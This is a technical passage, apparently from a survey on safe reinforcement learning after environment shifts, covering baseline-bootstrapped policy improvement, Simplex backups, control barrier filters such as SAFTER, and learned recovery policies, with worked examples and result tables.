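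One experiment with SPIBB tested a changed environment. The researchers trained a baseline to steer a simulated helicopter, then altered the random noise in its movement and recorded 10,000 transitions under the new conditions. A neural-network version of SPIBB still improved on the baseline when the noise was stronger. But the learner had data from the changed environment, and someone must collect such data before the method can help. The researchers measured returns but did not report how many of the baseline's actions had become unsafe.

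### Two meanings of "safe"

In safe policy improvement, a policy counts as "safe" if it is no worse than the baseline on average, even if it sometimes violates safety requirements. Galesloot and colleagues point out that SPIBB assumes the baseline is safe and does not limit how often the resulting policy breaks a safety requirement.

In a fixed environment, the difference between matching a baseline's average reward and avoiding accidents may not matter much, because a baseline with a long accident-free record sets a good standard. After the environment changes, the difference can matter a great deal. Suppose a delivery robot's baseline policy earns 10 points per trip and never falls. Then the floor gets wet, and the robot falls on one trip in five and earns nothing on those trips, so its average drops to 8. A faster policy earns 12 points on each successful trip but falls on three trips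 in ten. Its average is 8.4, so it counts as a safe improvement even though it causes 50% more falls.

A penalty of 100 points per fall would correct this ranking, with the baseline averaging −12 and the faster policy −21.6. But the baseline would still pass the test despite falling on one trip in five, because the test would be comparing it with itself.

Galesloot and colleagues add the missing requirement by combining SPIBB with their shield. But both would go wrong at the flooded junction if they used data from before the flood. Suppose the data contain no accidents, the acceptable risk is 20 per cent, and the shield uses Hoeffding's interval at $\delta_T=0.001$. After 100 visits, the upper limit on the main corridor's risk is 19.5 per cent, so the shield allows that route. It blocks the ramp because three visits are too few to rule out any level of risk. The combined method would therefore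 send the robot into the main corridor every time.

### Looser limits and estimated baselines

SPIBB either fixes an action's probability or leaves it entirely free, and researchers have tried several ways to relax this rule. Laroche and colleagues tested a variant in which the learner may lower the probability of a rarely tried action but not raise it. The variant has no guarantee of improvement, yet in most of their experiments it was safer than the original and collected more reward. At the junction, this variant would drop the ramp altogether because the ramp looks worst in the data, so the robot would never choose safely after the flood. Laroche and colleagues note that it may be better to keep trying the rare actions if the learner will collect further batches of data.

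Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, give the learner a budget for departures in each state:

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\left|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)\right|\le\epsilon$$

The error $e(s,a)$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$, so changing the probability of a well-tested action uses less of the budget. If we take $e$ to be exactly $1/\sqrt N$, the errors at the junction are 0.10 for the main corridor, 0.18 for the side corridor and 0.58 for the ramp. With a budget of 0.1, the learner can move 0.35 of the probability from the main corridor to the side corridor, but only 0.15 from the main corridor to the ramp. Even if all three visits to the ramp went very well, its probability could rise only to 0.25.

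Scholl and colleagues found an error in Nadjahi and colleagues' proof that this method is safe. The proof assumes that the uncertainty at the next step is, on average, less than $1/\gamma$ times the current uncertainty. The counterexample is a single action that leads to one of $n$ end states with equal probability. Each end state appears in the data about $1/n$ as often as the starting state, so its uncertainty is $\sqrt n$ times as large. With $\gamma=0.95$, the limit is 1.05, and two end states already exceed it with a factor of 1.41.

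The repaired method adds the condition that, in every state, the new policy's choices must be at least as good on average as the baseline's, according to the baseline's estimated action values. In experiments on two benchmarks, a heuristic version without a proof performed best in this family.

Other methods don't constrain the policy directly, but lower the estimated value of uncertain actions. One subtracts $\kappa/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$ from the reward, where $N(s,a)$ is the number of times action $a$ has been taken in state $s$ and $\kappa$ scales the penalty. With $\kappa$ at 1, the penalty is 0.58 for the ramp and 0.10 for the main corridor. This is reasonable as long as familiar actions are safer, but after the flood it steers the robot towards the water.

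The baseline itself may be unknown, for example when the data record what doctors did but not how they decided. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate its probabilities from the share of visits in which each action occurred. Their guarantee has an extra error term,

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|+4\ln(1/\delta')}{2N}}$$

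where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $N$ is now the number of recorded trajectories and $\delta'$ controls the chance that the baseline estimate is wrong. In their experiments, the method lost little performance compared with using the true baseline.

The ramp at the junction is underrepresented in the data, with 3 visits out of 133. Its estimated probability would therefore be 0.02 instead of 0.1, and SPIBB would copy that figure. After a shift, a doctor or a driver would notice that conditions had changed and act differently, but the estimate would still reflect their earlier behavior.

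The learner can also use its latest policy as the baseline. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, prove that a learner that keeps learning in its environment improves steadily if each update stays close enough to its current policy. Many small updates can take it far from its original policy. But if a change in the environment makes the current policy dangerous, the first updates will stay close to it.

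### Forecasting a changing environment

All these guarantees assume a fixed environment. In *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020) seek a new policy that performs no worse than a known safe policy in a future episode, after the environment has changed further.

One might expect a limit on how fast the transition probabilities change to be enough for such a guarantee. Chandak and colleagues show that it gives a very weak one. If the probabilities for each action shift by at most $\epsilon_P$ in total between episodes and the rewards stay the same, a policy's performance can still change by up to

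$$\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon_P$$

per episode. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon_P=0.001$, this is $9.9R_{\max}$, or about a tenth of the highest possible return.

They assume instead that each policy's performance follows a smooth trend. Their algorithm, SPIN, works as follows:

1. It estimates what a candidate policy would have earned in each past episode by reweighting the recorded results. If the old policy chose an action with probability 0.2 and the candidate would choose it with probability 0.4, that step doubles the weight of the rewards that follow.
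2. It fits a curve to these estimates and extends the curve to the future episode.
3. It measures the uncertainty of the forecast with a "wild bootstrap". It takes each episode's deviation from the curve, flips its sign at random and fits the curve again. Many repetitions show how far the forecast could be off.
4. It does the same for the safe policy and adopts the candidate only if the lower limit of the candidate's forecast is above the upper limit of the safe policy's forecast.

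SPIN searches for candidates using one part of the data and tests them on another, because the best of many candidates usually looks better than it is when judged on the same data used to choose it.

Chandak and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender system where users' interests changed with the seasons, and on a diabetes treatment simulator where patients' sensitivity to insulin varied. They allowed a 5 per cent chance of adopting a worse policy. The table shows how often each method adopted a worse policy in the recommender system. A speed of 0 means that users' interests did not change.

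| Method | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Test that assumes a fixed environment | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

The test that assumes a fixed environment failed most often when the environment changed slowly. Fast change makes past results vary so much that the test can rarely confirm an improvement, and the agent keeps the safe policy. Slow change leaves the results looking consistent, so the test accepts, with high confidence, policies that are already going out of date. Chandak and colleagues conclude that slow change can be more "deceptive" than fast change.

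These percentages count only policies that did worse than the known safe policy. In the diabetes simulator, that policy represents a doctor's initial prescription, which was close to the best for the patient's original condition. If the patient's insulin sensitivity rises until the prescribed dose is dangerous, an algorithm that keeps prescribing it still has a violation rate of zero. The environments changed, but the experiments didn't measure whether the safe policy had become harmful or how many safe doses remained.

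The reweighting in the first step requires the policies that collected the data to give every action in every state at least some minimum probability, since the method can't estimate the results of actions that never occur. When most actions are dangerous, an agent that meets this condition has to sometimes take dangerous actions.

A sudden shift breaks the assumption of a smooth trend, and Chandak and colleagues say the method is then no longer guaranteed to be safe. Suppose a robot's policy earns 10 points in each of 100 episodes, then damage to a wheel reduces this to 2 points. After five episodes with the damaged wheel, a straight line fitted to all 105 results still predicts about 8.5 points for the next one. The forecasts for both the candidate and the safe policy can be wrong for this reason. If the test rejects the candidate, the robot returns to the safe policy, which the damage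 may have made dangerous.

### Baselines that guide exploration

The baselines discussed so far supply recorded data and a standard to beat, but a baseline can also act in the new environment while the learner is still unreliable. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* starts from deliberately pessimistic policies, for example ones trained in a learned model that penalises the agent for leaving the region covered by the model's training data. The method assumes that such a policy is safe in the real environment.

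*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) trains a "safe guide" in a simulator or laboratory, where accidents are acceptable. The guide receives the safety costs but no reward for any particular task. It learns to move around as much as possible while keeping its expected cost under a limit, so it can later help with many tasks.

In the target environment, a new policy called the student learns the actual task. At the start of each episode the student acts, and the guide takes over after the first unsafe event and stays in control until the episode ends. The student also receives a bonus for behaving like the guide:

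$$\omega\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{guide}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(a\mid s)}$$

The weight $\omega$ rises when the student's costs are too high and falls when they are acceptable.

The tests used simulated robots that had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. In the hardest test, the simulator placed the goal, eight hazards and a vase at random in every episode. Only the guided learner and one competitor stayed within the cost limit throughout training, and the competitor had access to an expert already trained on the target task. Starting the student from a pretrained policy worked less well, because the policy became unsafe while adapting to the new reward. When only the guide collected data, training was safe but the student did not learn a policy that was both safe and optimal.

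Yang and colleagues prove that a guide that is safe in the source environment is also safe in the target if both environments have the same actions and safety-related dynamics and the target's cost limit is no stricter. They warn that the guide may not help if the costs or the agent's typical trajectories change. In their experiments, they gave the agent a new task but kept these dynamics, so they did not test a guide whose actions had become unsafe.

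In that situation, the adaptive weight could make matters worse. Suppose the guide chooses the only safe action 10 per cent of the time. A student that chooses it 90 per cent of the time receives a bonus of $\omega\ln(0.1/0.9) \approx -2.2\omega$, which is a penalty. If the student has accidents because it imitates the guide, its costs rise and $\omega$ grows, which pushes the student to imitate the guide even more.

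### Learning only from safe behaviour

A stricter approach is to let the safe policy collect all the data. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) do this in *Safe-Support Q-Learning* so that an agent can learn without ever visiting an unsafe state. Their behaviour policy need not be good at the task, but it must stay in the safe region and vary its actions enough for the agent to learn.

As with actions that a shield blocks, the agent gets no evidence against actions it never tries, and ordinary Q-learning may overestimate them. Lim and colleagues therefore change the value that the agent learns from each transition to

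$$r+\gamma\lambda\ln\sum_{a'}\tilde\pi_b(a'\mid s')\,e^{Q(s',a')/\lambda}$$

where $\tilde\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy with a very small probability added for every action, and $\lambda$ sets how closely the agent follows it. Actions that the behaviour policy rarely takes add little to the sum, even if their estimated values are high. The best policy under this rule chooses each action with probability proportional to $\tilde\pi_b(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$.

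Suppose the behaviour policy always picks the same one of four actions, and the smoothing gives each of the others a probability of 0.25 per cent. If all four have equal estimated values, the learned policy chooses them with these same smoothed probabilities. One of the other actions would need an estimated value about $6\lambda$ higher than the usual action's to become as likely. If a shift makes one of these rare actions the only safe one, the agent will almost never choose it, and the behaviour policy will never produce the data that could raise its estimated value.

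Lim and colleagues tested the method on a 16-cell grid with hazards and on balancing a pole on a cart. On the grid, the agent learned a better policy than the one that collected its data. On the cart, it usually matched or beat the existing methods and kept the pole closer to upright at the same level of reward. But when they had to estimate the behaviour policy for continuous actions from recorded data, the agent became too cautious and earned little reward.

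They did not test what happens when a change in the environment makes the behaviour policy unsafe. They acknowledge that keeping such a policy strictly inside the safe region can be difficult in some environments, and that a policy trained to imitate safe data may still leave it. For that reason, when the behaviour policy comes from recorded data, they don't let it act and train only on the recorded transitions. An agent trained this way causes no accidents while it learns, but it can't detect that the environment has changed since the data was recorded.

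## Backup manoeuvres and learned recovery policies

Unlike a safe baseline, which has to do the task acceptably well, a backup only has to get the agent out of danger, for example by braking, hovering or climbing. Engineers can therefore often keep it simple enough to verify. Another policy can do the task, as long as the backup takes over early enough. The latest safe moment for this depends on how well the backup works in current conditions, so a change in the environment can make the usual handover too late.

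### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. As *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes it, an advanced controller performs well but nobody can verify it, which is also true of most learned policies. A simpler backup controller has a proof of safety. A decision module checks the advanced controller's proposed actions and switches to the backup when necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up.

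The decision module relies on a set $\mathcal{R}$ of recoverable states. Every state in $\mathcal{R}$ meets the safety constraints, and the backup controller keeps the system inside $\mathcal{R}$ if it starts there. Suppose the module makes a decision every $\Delta$ seconds, and let $F_\Delta(x,u)$ be the state that the system reaches from $x$ if it carries out action $u$ until the next decision. The module allows the action only if

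$$F_\Delta(x,u)\in\mathcal{R}$$

and the system meets the constraints on the way. If the condition holds, the backup will still work at the next decision. If it fails, the module switches to the backup at once, which works because the present state $x$ is in $\mathcal{R}$. The next state is in $\mathcal{R}$ in both cases, so a system that starts in $\mathcal{R}$ never leaves it. A module that checked only the present state could let the system leave $\mathcal{R}$ between two decisions, and the backup would then take over too late.

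At 20 metres per second on a dry road, the car needs 25.5 metres to stop. The module decides every 0.1 seconds, and the policy proposes accelerating at 3 metres per second squared. By the next decision, the car would have travelled 2 metres and would need another 26.3 metres to stop. The module must therefore switch to braking now unless the barrier is at least 28.3 metres away.

A designer can avoid predicting the result of each action by shrinking $\mathcal{R}$ by a safety margin equal to the state's maximum rate of change multiplied by the length of a time step. The module then switches to the backup as soon as the state lies outside the smaller set. This is easier to compute, but the backup sometimes takes over when the proposed action would have been harmless.

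The module also needs a rule for returning control. If it returned control as soon as the danger passed, the two controllers might alternate rapidly. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore keeps the backup in charge for a minimum time, called the dwell time, so that the system is stable before the other controller resumes. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the safety argument holds only if the decision module and the backup run correctly in every control cycle, so an operating-system crash that stops either one leaves the machine unprotected.

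The architecture can fail after a shift even when every component runs correctly. If friction falls from 0.8 to 0.42, the car needs 48.5 metres to stop, but a module that still uses the old $\mathcal{R}$ may wait until the barrier is 28.3 metres away. The car then hits it at about 13 metres per second under full braking. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that safe switching depends on how designers characterise the recoverable region. The paper also mentions architectures that combine several backups to make the system less cautious. After a shift, the module would also have to determine which backups still work.

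### Control barrier functions

For a system with many continuous variables, $\mathcal{R}$ can be very hard to compute. A control barrier function instead describes a safe set by a single number $h(x)$, which is positive inside the set and zero on its boundary. For a robot, $h$ might be the distance to the nearest obstacle. If the state changes at the rate $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, the controller may choose only actions that satisfy

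$$\nabla h(x)^\top\left(f(x)+g(x)u\right)+\alpha h(x)\ge 0$$

The first term is the rate at which $h$ changes, so $h$ may fall at a rate of at most $\alpha h$. The closer the system is to the boundary, the more slowly it must approach. If $h$ always falls at the maximum rate, it equals $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$ after $t$ seconds, which never reaches zero. A safety filter picks the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed. It often changes the action only slightly, whereas a Simplex module replaces it entirely.

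The condition can hold in a dead end if the machine's brakes are weaker than the filter requires. Suppose $h$ is the car's distance to the barrier and $\alpha$ is 1 per second. The filter then allows 20 metres per second at a distance of 20 metres, although the car needs 25.5 metres to stop. To keep meeting the condition, the car would have to brake at 20 metres per second squared, but on a dry road it can brake at only 7.8. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the car slow down earlier, but the right value depends on the brakes and the road.

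### Backup barrier functions

A backup barrier function adds a check that a prescribed manoeuvre would still work. Let $\varphi_b(\tau;x)$ be the state after the backup has run for $\tau$ seconds from state $x$. The conditions are

$$h(\varphi_b(\tau;x))\ge 0\ \text{ for all } 0\le\tau\le T,\qquad h_B(\varphi_b(T;x))\ge 0$$

The first condition requires the manoeuvre to stay safe until time $T$, and the second requires it to end in a terminal set, described by $h_B$, where the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely. For a car, this could mean being stopped in front of the barrier.

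The terminal condition matters when the horizon $T$ is short. If the car starts braking at 20 metres per second, 20 metres from the barrier, it covers 16 metres in the first second. With $T$ at one second, the first condition holds, but the second fails because the car is still moving at 12 metres per second with 4 metres left.

The result depends on the chosen backup, and a more capable one gives the learning agent more room to explore.

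### How SAFTER filters a command

*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) applies these conditions to the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that has to reach a goal among obstacles. The learned policy chooses the robot's forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate ten times a second, and a fixed walking controller moves the legs. The Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) algorithm trains the policy (the actor) together with an estimate of long-term reward (the critic).

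Each decision has six steps:

1. The policy proposes a command.
2. The filter converts up to 120 laser range readings into obstacle points and checks that the robot keeps them outside an ellipse around its body.
3. It predicts the backup manoeuvre, in which the commanded speeds decay to zero. It checks every obstacle point at 20 moments over the next four seconds, which gives 2,400 future conditions.
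4. It checks that the manoeuvre ends with all obstacle points outside a larger ellipse, with extra clearance if the robot is still moving.
5. It combines these conditions and the limits on the command into one safety value.
6. If the proposed command would reduce this value too quickly, the filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the barrier condition.

The fifth step uses a smooth version of the minimum:

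$$\text{softmin}_\kappa(c_1,\dots,c_M)=-\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{-\kappa c_i}$$

This value is never above the true minimum, so if it is at least zero, every condition holds. With $M$ conditions, it can be below the minimum by up to $\ln(M)/\kappa$. For 2,760 obstacle conditions and $\kappa = 50$, this gap can reach 0.16, so the filter may reject some safe commands.

After this step, only one linear condition remains, $a\hat u+b\ge0$. Here $\hat u$ is a target that the actual command follows with a short delay, $a$ describes how each part of the target affects the safety value, and $b$ contains everything that does not depend on the target. The filter calculates $\Omega=a\hat u_{\text{nom}}+b$ for the target $\hat u_{\text{nom}}$ that corresponds to the proposed command and corrects it by a projection:

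$$\hat u^*=\hat u_{\text{nom}}+a^\top\frac{\max\{0,-\Omega\}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

Suppose the policy proposes moving forward at 1.5 metres per second, with no sideways motion or turning. If $a=(-1,\,0.5,\,0)$ and $b=0.5$, then $\Omega=-1$ and $\lVert a\rVert^2=1.25$. The correction is $0.8a^\top$, so the new target is 0.7 metres per second forward and 0.4 sideways. The robot slows down and steps away from the obstacle. If $\Omega$ had been positive, the filter would have left the proposal unchanged.

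The formula has no solution when $a$ is zero and $b$ is negative, because no target can improve the safety value at that moment. The filter also clips the final command to the robot's speed limits, and the clipped command may no longer satisfy the barrier condition.

The complete filter takes about 2.5 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with 30.5 when a numerical solver handles all the conditions separately. This makes it practical to use throughout training. The critic learns from the filtered command, since that is what the robot carried out. The actor's updates account for how the filter would alter each proposal, so if the filter cancels any extra push towards an obstacle, the actor receives no learning signal to push harder.

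### Results in narrower passages

Cinun and Hu trained the policy on five simulated maps and tested it on three others. Low-Shift had more obstacles and swapped the start and goal areas, Medium-Shift had narrower passages, and High-Shift had even tighter gaps and obstacles of new sizes and shapes. The two larger shifts left the robot less room for safe movement, although the experiment did not measure how many safe actions remained.

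The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the robot reached its goal. The solver variant uses the same backup and combined safety value as SAFTER but finds the correction by numerical optimisation.

| Method | Low-Shift | Medium-Shift | High-Shift | Real layout 1 | Real layout 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFTER | 98.8 | 88.6 | 61.4 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| Solver variant | 99.4 | 75.0 | 67.4 | not tested | not tested |
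| Filter for current safety only | 69.0 | 48.4 | 33.8 | 56.7 | 16.7 |
| SAC without a filter | 34.2 | 20.8 | 17.4 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

Both methods that checked the backup did much better than the filter that checked only current safety. The solver variant did better than SAFTER on the hardest map but worse on Medium-Shift. This suggests that the advantage comes mainly from checking the backup rather than from how the filter calculates its correction.

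SAFTER still failed in 38.6 per cent of episodes on the hardest map, all ending in a collision, a fall or contact with the boundary wall. Its safety theorem applies to a simplified robot under continuous control. The actual filter acts ten times a second and checks the backup only every 0.2 seconds, and the walking controller may not follow the command exactly.

The terminal condition may also be too strict for narrow passages. The larger ellipse extends 0.99 metres to each side of the robot, so the check fails if the robot would stop in the middle of a gap less than about 2 metres wide, facing along it, even though the robot is only 31 centimetres wide and could stand there safely. When a shift narrows the gaps, the set of states this backup can certify may therefore shrink faster than the set of safe states.

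Training also included a small penalty whenever the filter changed a command. Without this penalty, success fell slightly on Low-Shift, to 95.6 per cent, but rose to 94.4 per cent on Medium-Shift and 76.2 per cent on High-Shift. A policy that has learned to avoid intervention on familiar maps may perform worse on maps where it needs more intervention. Success on High-Shift fell to 6.2 per cent when training kept the penalty but ignored the effect of the projection in the actor's updates.

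On the training maps, SAFTER's policy reached the goal in 99.7 per cent of episodes with the filter on and 95.1 per cent with it off. For the policy trained with the current-safety filter, the rate fell from 90.1 to 76.6 per cent. The SAFTER policy had evidently learned some of the caution itself, but the comparison did not include new maps.

SAFTER was also tested on a physical robot, with 30 trials per method on each of two obstacle layouts. It succeeded 22 times on the first layout and 23 on the second, while the current-safety filter succeeded 17 and 5 times. Another competing method succeeded 19 times on the first layout, only three fewer than SAFTER.

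All these shifts changed the layout, which the robot's laser scanner can measure directly, and none deliberately changed how the robot moves. The backup model assumes that the robot's speed decays at a rate of 8 per second, so it predicts that a robot moving at 2 metres per second will stop within 25 centimetres. On a slippery floor the robot might slide further, and the filter would then approve commands that leave too little room to stop.

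### Learned recovery policies

Braking is simple to describe, but catching a stumbling robot is not, so a designer may have to train a recovery policy. In 2021 Thananjeyan and others published Recovery RL, which combines a task policy, a recovery policy and a safety critic. The safety critic is a learned function that estimates future failure under a policy $\pi$:

$$Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_c^t c_t\,\middle|\,s_0=s,\ a_0=a\right]$$

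The cost $c_t$ is 1 when a failure occurs, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. Without the discount $\gamma_c$, the critic's value would be the probability of eventual failure. The agent takes the task policy's action if this value is below a threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$a_t=\begin{cases}a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_c^{\pi}(s_t,a_{\text{task}})<\varepsilon\\ a_{\text{recovery}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

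Recovery RL estimates an action's danger by assuming that the task policy will keep acting afterwards. Zhang and colleagues' newer method assumes instead that the recovery policy will take over. Suppose that after a certain action, an untrained task policy would crash 60 per cent of the time and the recovery policy 2 per cent. With a threshold of 10 per cent, Recovery RL blocks the action and the newer method allows it.

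The newer rule separates dead ends exactly from safe states if there is no randomness, every dead end leads to failure within $H$ steps, and the recovery policy is the best possible. An action that leads to a dead end then has a critic value of at least $\gamma_c^H$, while an action that leads to a safe state has a value of zero. If $\gamma_c$ is 0.9 and $H$ is 10, $\gamma_c^H$ is about 0.349, so a threshold of 0.34 separates the two kinds of action. In practice, Zhang and colleagues use a small threshold to allow for randomness and errors in the critic.

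The critic and the recovery policy learn from 2 million recorded transitions. Half come from an agent learning the task and half from random actions, which add more varied failures. In states where every recorded action ended badly, the recovery policy can choose an action missing from the data, since an unknown action might be safe. A version restricted to known actions could not keep the agent safe there. If the environment changes and the only safe action left is unfamiliar, this freedom could help, but the choice would still be a guess.

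In a simulated navigation task with hazards, an unconstrained learner had 12,375 violations during training and later earned an average reward of 12.6. Recovery RL had 408 violations and earned 1.2, while the newer method had 236 and earned 14.1. With a more complex four-legged robot, both recovery methods earned 7.0, but the newer one had more violations, 706 compared with 546.

A recovery policy of this kind can also protect a trained policy without retraining it. In the first navigation task, the unconstrained policy violated the constraints in 75.3 per cent of test episodes. With the critic and the recovery policy attached, it had no violations in 500 episodes, although its reward fell to 10.6. These experiments did not test recovery after a change in the environment.

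### How an old critic misplaces the boundary

Zhang and colleagues keep the safety critic and the recovery policy fixed while the task policy learns, because a changing intervention rule would make learning unstable. If the environment changes, the critic's boundary is still based on the old data.

In a hypothetical example, a walking robot switches to its recovery policy when the critic estimates a risk of at least 10 per cent. The robot then picks up a heavy load, which makes it harder to balance.

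| Sideways lean | Critic's estimate | Actual risk with the load |
|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 1% | 2% |
| 20 degrees | 3% | 12% |
| 25 degrees | 8% | 60% |
| 35 degrees | 70% | 98% |

The task policy stays in control at a lean of 25 degrees, where even an immediate handover would now fail 60 per cent of the time. The recovery policy should take over before the lean reaches 20 degrees. Lowering the threshold to 2 per cent would trigger the handover between 10 and 20 degrees, but the designer cannot choose the right threshold without knowing how the load changed the risks.

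Training the critic on new experience would help, but a critic learns where danger begins mainly from failures, which a good recovery policy makes rare. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, call this the safety paradox. They analyse an estimate of $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^N]$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation, based on $K$ independent trajectories. The expected relative error is at most

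$$\frac{|\ln\gamma|}{\sqrt K}\,\sigma_N+\frac{(\ln\gamma)^2\sigma_N^2}{\gamma^{\mu_N}}$$

where $\mu_N$ and $\sigma_N$ are the mean and standard deviation of $N$. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and 100 trajectories, the limit is about 2 per cent if failures occur after 20 steps on average with a standard deviation of 10. If both figures are ten times larger, the limit exceeds 700 per cent and no longer says anything useful. The actual error may be much smaller, but the theorem gives no assurance that it is.

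One remedy is to train a second policy that tries to violate the constraints, and to have it collect half the data whenever violations become too rare. This reduced violations by the main policy in simulated tasks, but doing the same on a physical robot would mean deliberately causing accidents.

Even a correct critic cannot make up for a poor backup. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, let a backup policy intervene when the learner proposes an action that is less safe than following the backup. The learner receives a penalty and treats the intervention as the end of the episode. They prove that the final policy $\hat\pi$, used without the backup, satisfies

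$$\bar V^{\hat\pi}\le\bar V^{\mu}+\epsilon$$

where $\bar V$ is a discounted measure of the probability of failure, $\mu$ is the backup and $\epsilon$ allows for imperfect learning. If a shift raised the backup's failure measure from 0.01 to 0.30, then even a new guarantee calculated for the changed environment would allow the learned policy to fail about as often.

### When recovery often fails

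*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) studies how an agent can learn from a recovery policy that sometimes fails. Its simulated walking robots have a safe region around a normal standing position. When a robot leaves this region, a previously trained recovery policy takes over until the robot returns or falls. The region starts small and grows during training, which gives the task policy more freedom.

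The task policy should not learn from the recovery policy's actions as though it had chosen them itself. SafeExplorer therefore leaves the recovery steps out of the ordinary policy update, though their consequences still count towards the return. It adds a separate imitation loss for those steps:

$$L_{\text{imitate}}=-\frac{\lambda}{N_{\text{rec}}}\sum_{t\in\text{recovery}}w_t\ln\pi_\theta(a_t^{\text{rec}}\mid s_t)$$

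Here $N_{\text{rec}}$ is the number of recovery steps, $\lambda$ sets the strength of imitation and $\pi_\theta$ is the task policy. The weight $w_t$ is 1 if that recovery attempt returned the robot to the safe region and 0 if it ended in a fall, so the task policy imitates all of each successful attempt and ignores failed ones.

This filter mattered most for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose recovery policy was unreliable. When the researchers replayed the recovery policy from states that trained agents had reached, it succeeded only 70 to 91 per cent of the time, compared with 97 to 100 per cent for the other two robots. With the filter, the agent reached the required reward in all ten training runs, while no version without it did so in more than two.

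Throughout training, Ant fell an average of 866 times with SafeExplorer and 37,600 times with PPO, a standard learning algorithm that used no recovery policy. CPO, a constrained algorithm, had 838 falls but earned less than half of SafeExplorer's reward. The 866 falls do not include those needed to train SafeExplorer's recovery policy. When Daneshmand and colleagues included these, the reduction relative to PPO shrank from 43-fold to twofold. Reusing one recovery policy for many tasks would spread these additional falls across them.

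They then tested recovery controllers of different quality on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot. They collected 200 states in which the robot was about to fall and measured how many each controller could recover from. The table shows the results of training for 8 million steps with the same handover rule.

| Recovery controller | Falls during training | Reward during training |
|---|---|---|
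| None | 37,954 | 848 |
| Saves 97% | 9,634 | 636 |
| Saves 72% | 120,080 | 29 |
| Saves 58% | 115,608 | 30 |

The best controller reduced falls to about a quarter of the number in training without a recovery controller. The two weaker ones led to about three times as many falls as training without one, and the robot barely learned the task. A controller that recovers the robot most times it starts to fall can therefore still increase the total number of falls if it takes over often and prevents the robot from learning to stay upright.

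Results also depended on when the controller took over. In an earlier version of the test, the handover rule did not respond properly when the robot's body sank towards the ground, and in 61 per cent of the falls the recovery controller had not acted at all during the episode. In that version, training with the controller that saved 58 per cent led to only 1.1 to 1.45 times as many falls as training without recovery, because the controller rarely took over.

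The Walker2D environment did not change, so the experiment does not show what happens when a shift weakens a good controller. But extra weight or a slippery floor could plausibly reduce a 97 per cent success rate to 72 per cent. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring the success rate before training begins, and a designer would have to measure it again after a shift. Failures do no damage in a simulator that reproduces the new conditions, but trying a 72 per cent controller from 200 dangerous states on a physical robot would cause about 56 falls.

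## Judging when to be cautious, fall back or ask for help

A recovery policy helps only if something triggers it in time. The trigger is usually a risk estimate from a model or a learned safety critic. That estimate may be wrong after the environment changes, so the agent also needs a measure of how reliable the estimate is.

### Three separate judgements

An agent deciding whether to fall back has to judge whether the environment has changed, whether an action is risky, and whether it knows enough to tell. The answers can differ. Repainting a corridor changes the camera images but leaves the floor as safe as before. A narrow ledge is risky even if nothing about it has changed. A robot that encounters gravel for the first time may have no basis for judging the risk.

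The right response depends on the problem. If the environment has changed, the agent should give its old data less weight. If the agent knows an action is risky, it should choose another. If it doesn't know the risk, it can run a harmless test, ask someone, or treat the action as dangerous.

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data would remove. If one robot has slipped in 5,000 of 10,000 attempts and another in one of two, the estimated risk of slipping is about 50 per cent for both, but the second robot's estimate has much higher epistemic uncertainty.

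A detector designed for one kind of change can miss another. In one of the grid experiments by Wibowo and colleagues, the penalty for hitting an obstacle fell from 10 to 1, while the obstacles and the agent's movements stayed the same. A detector that compares predicted with actual movement would miss this change. Another experiment shifted the agent's view by one cell in each direction, so a cell that looked free could contain an obstacle even though no obstacle had moved.

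### Disagreement within an ensemble

A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several neural networks on the same task from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to agree where they have plenty of data and differ where they have little. If five networks put the risk of an action at 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2 per cent, the agent has some reason to trust the average, but it has very little if the estimates are 1, 5, 20, 40 and 70 per cent.

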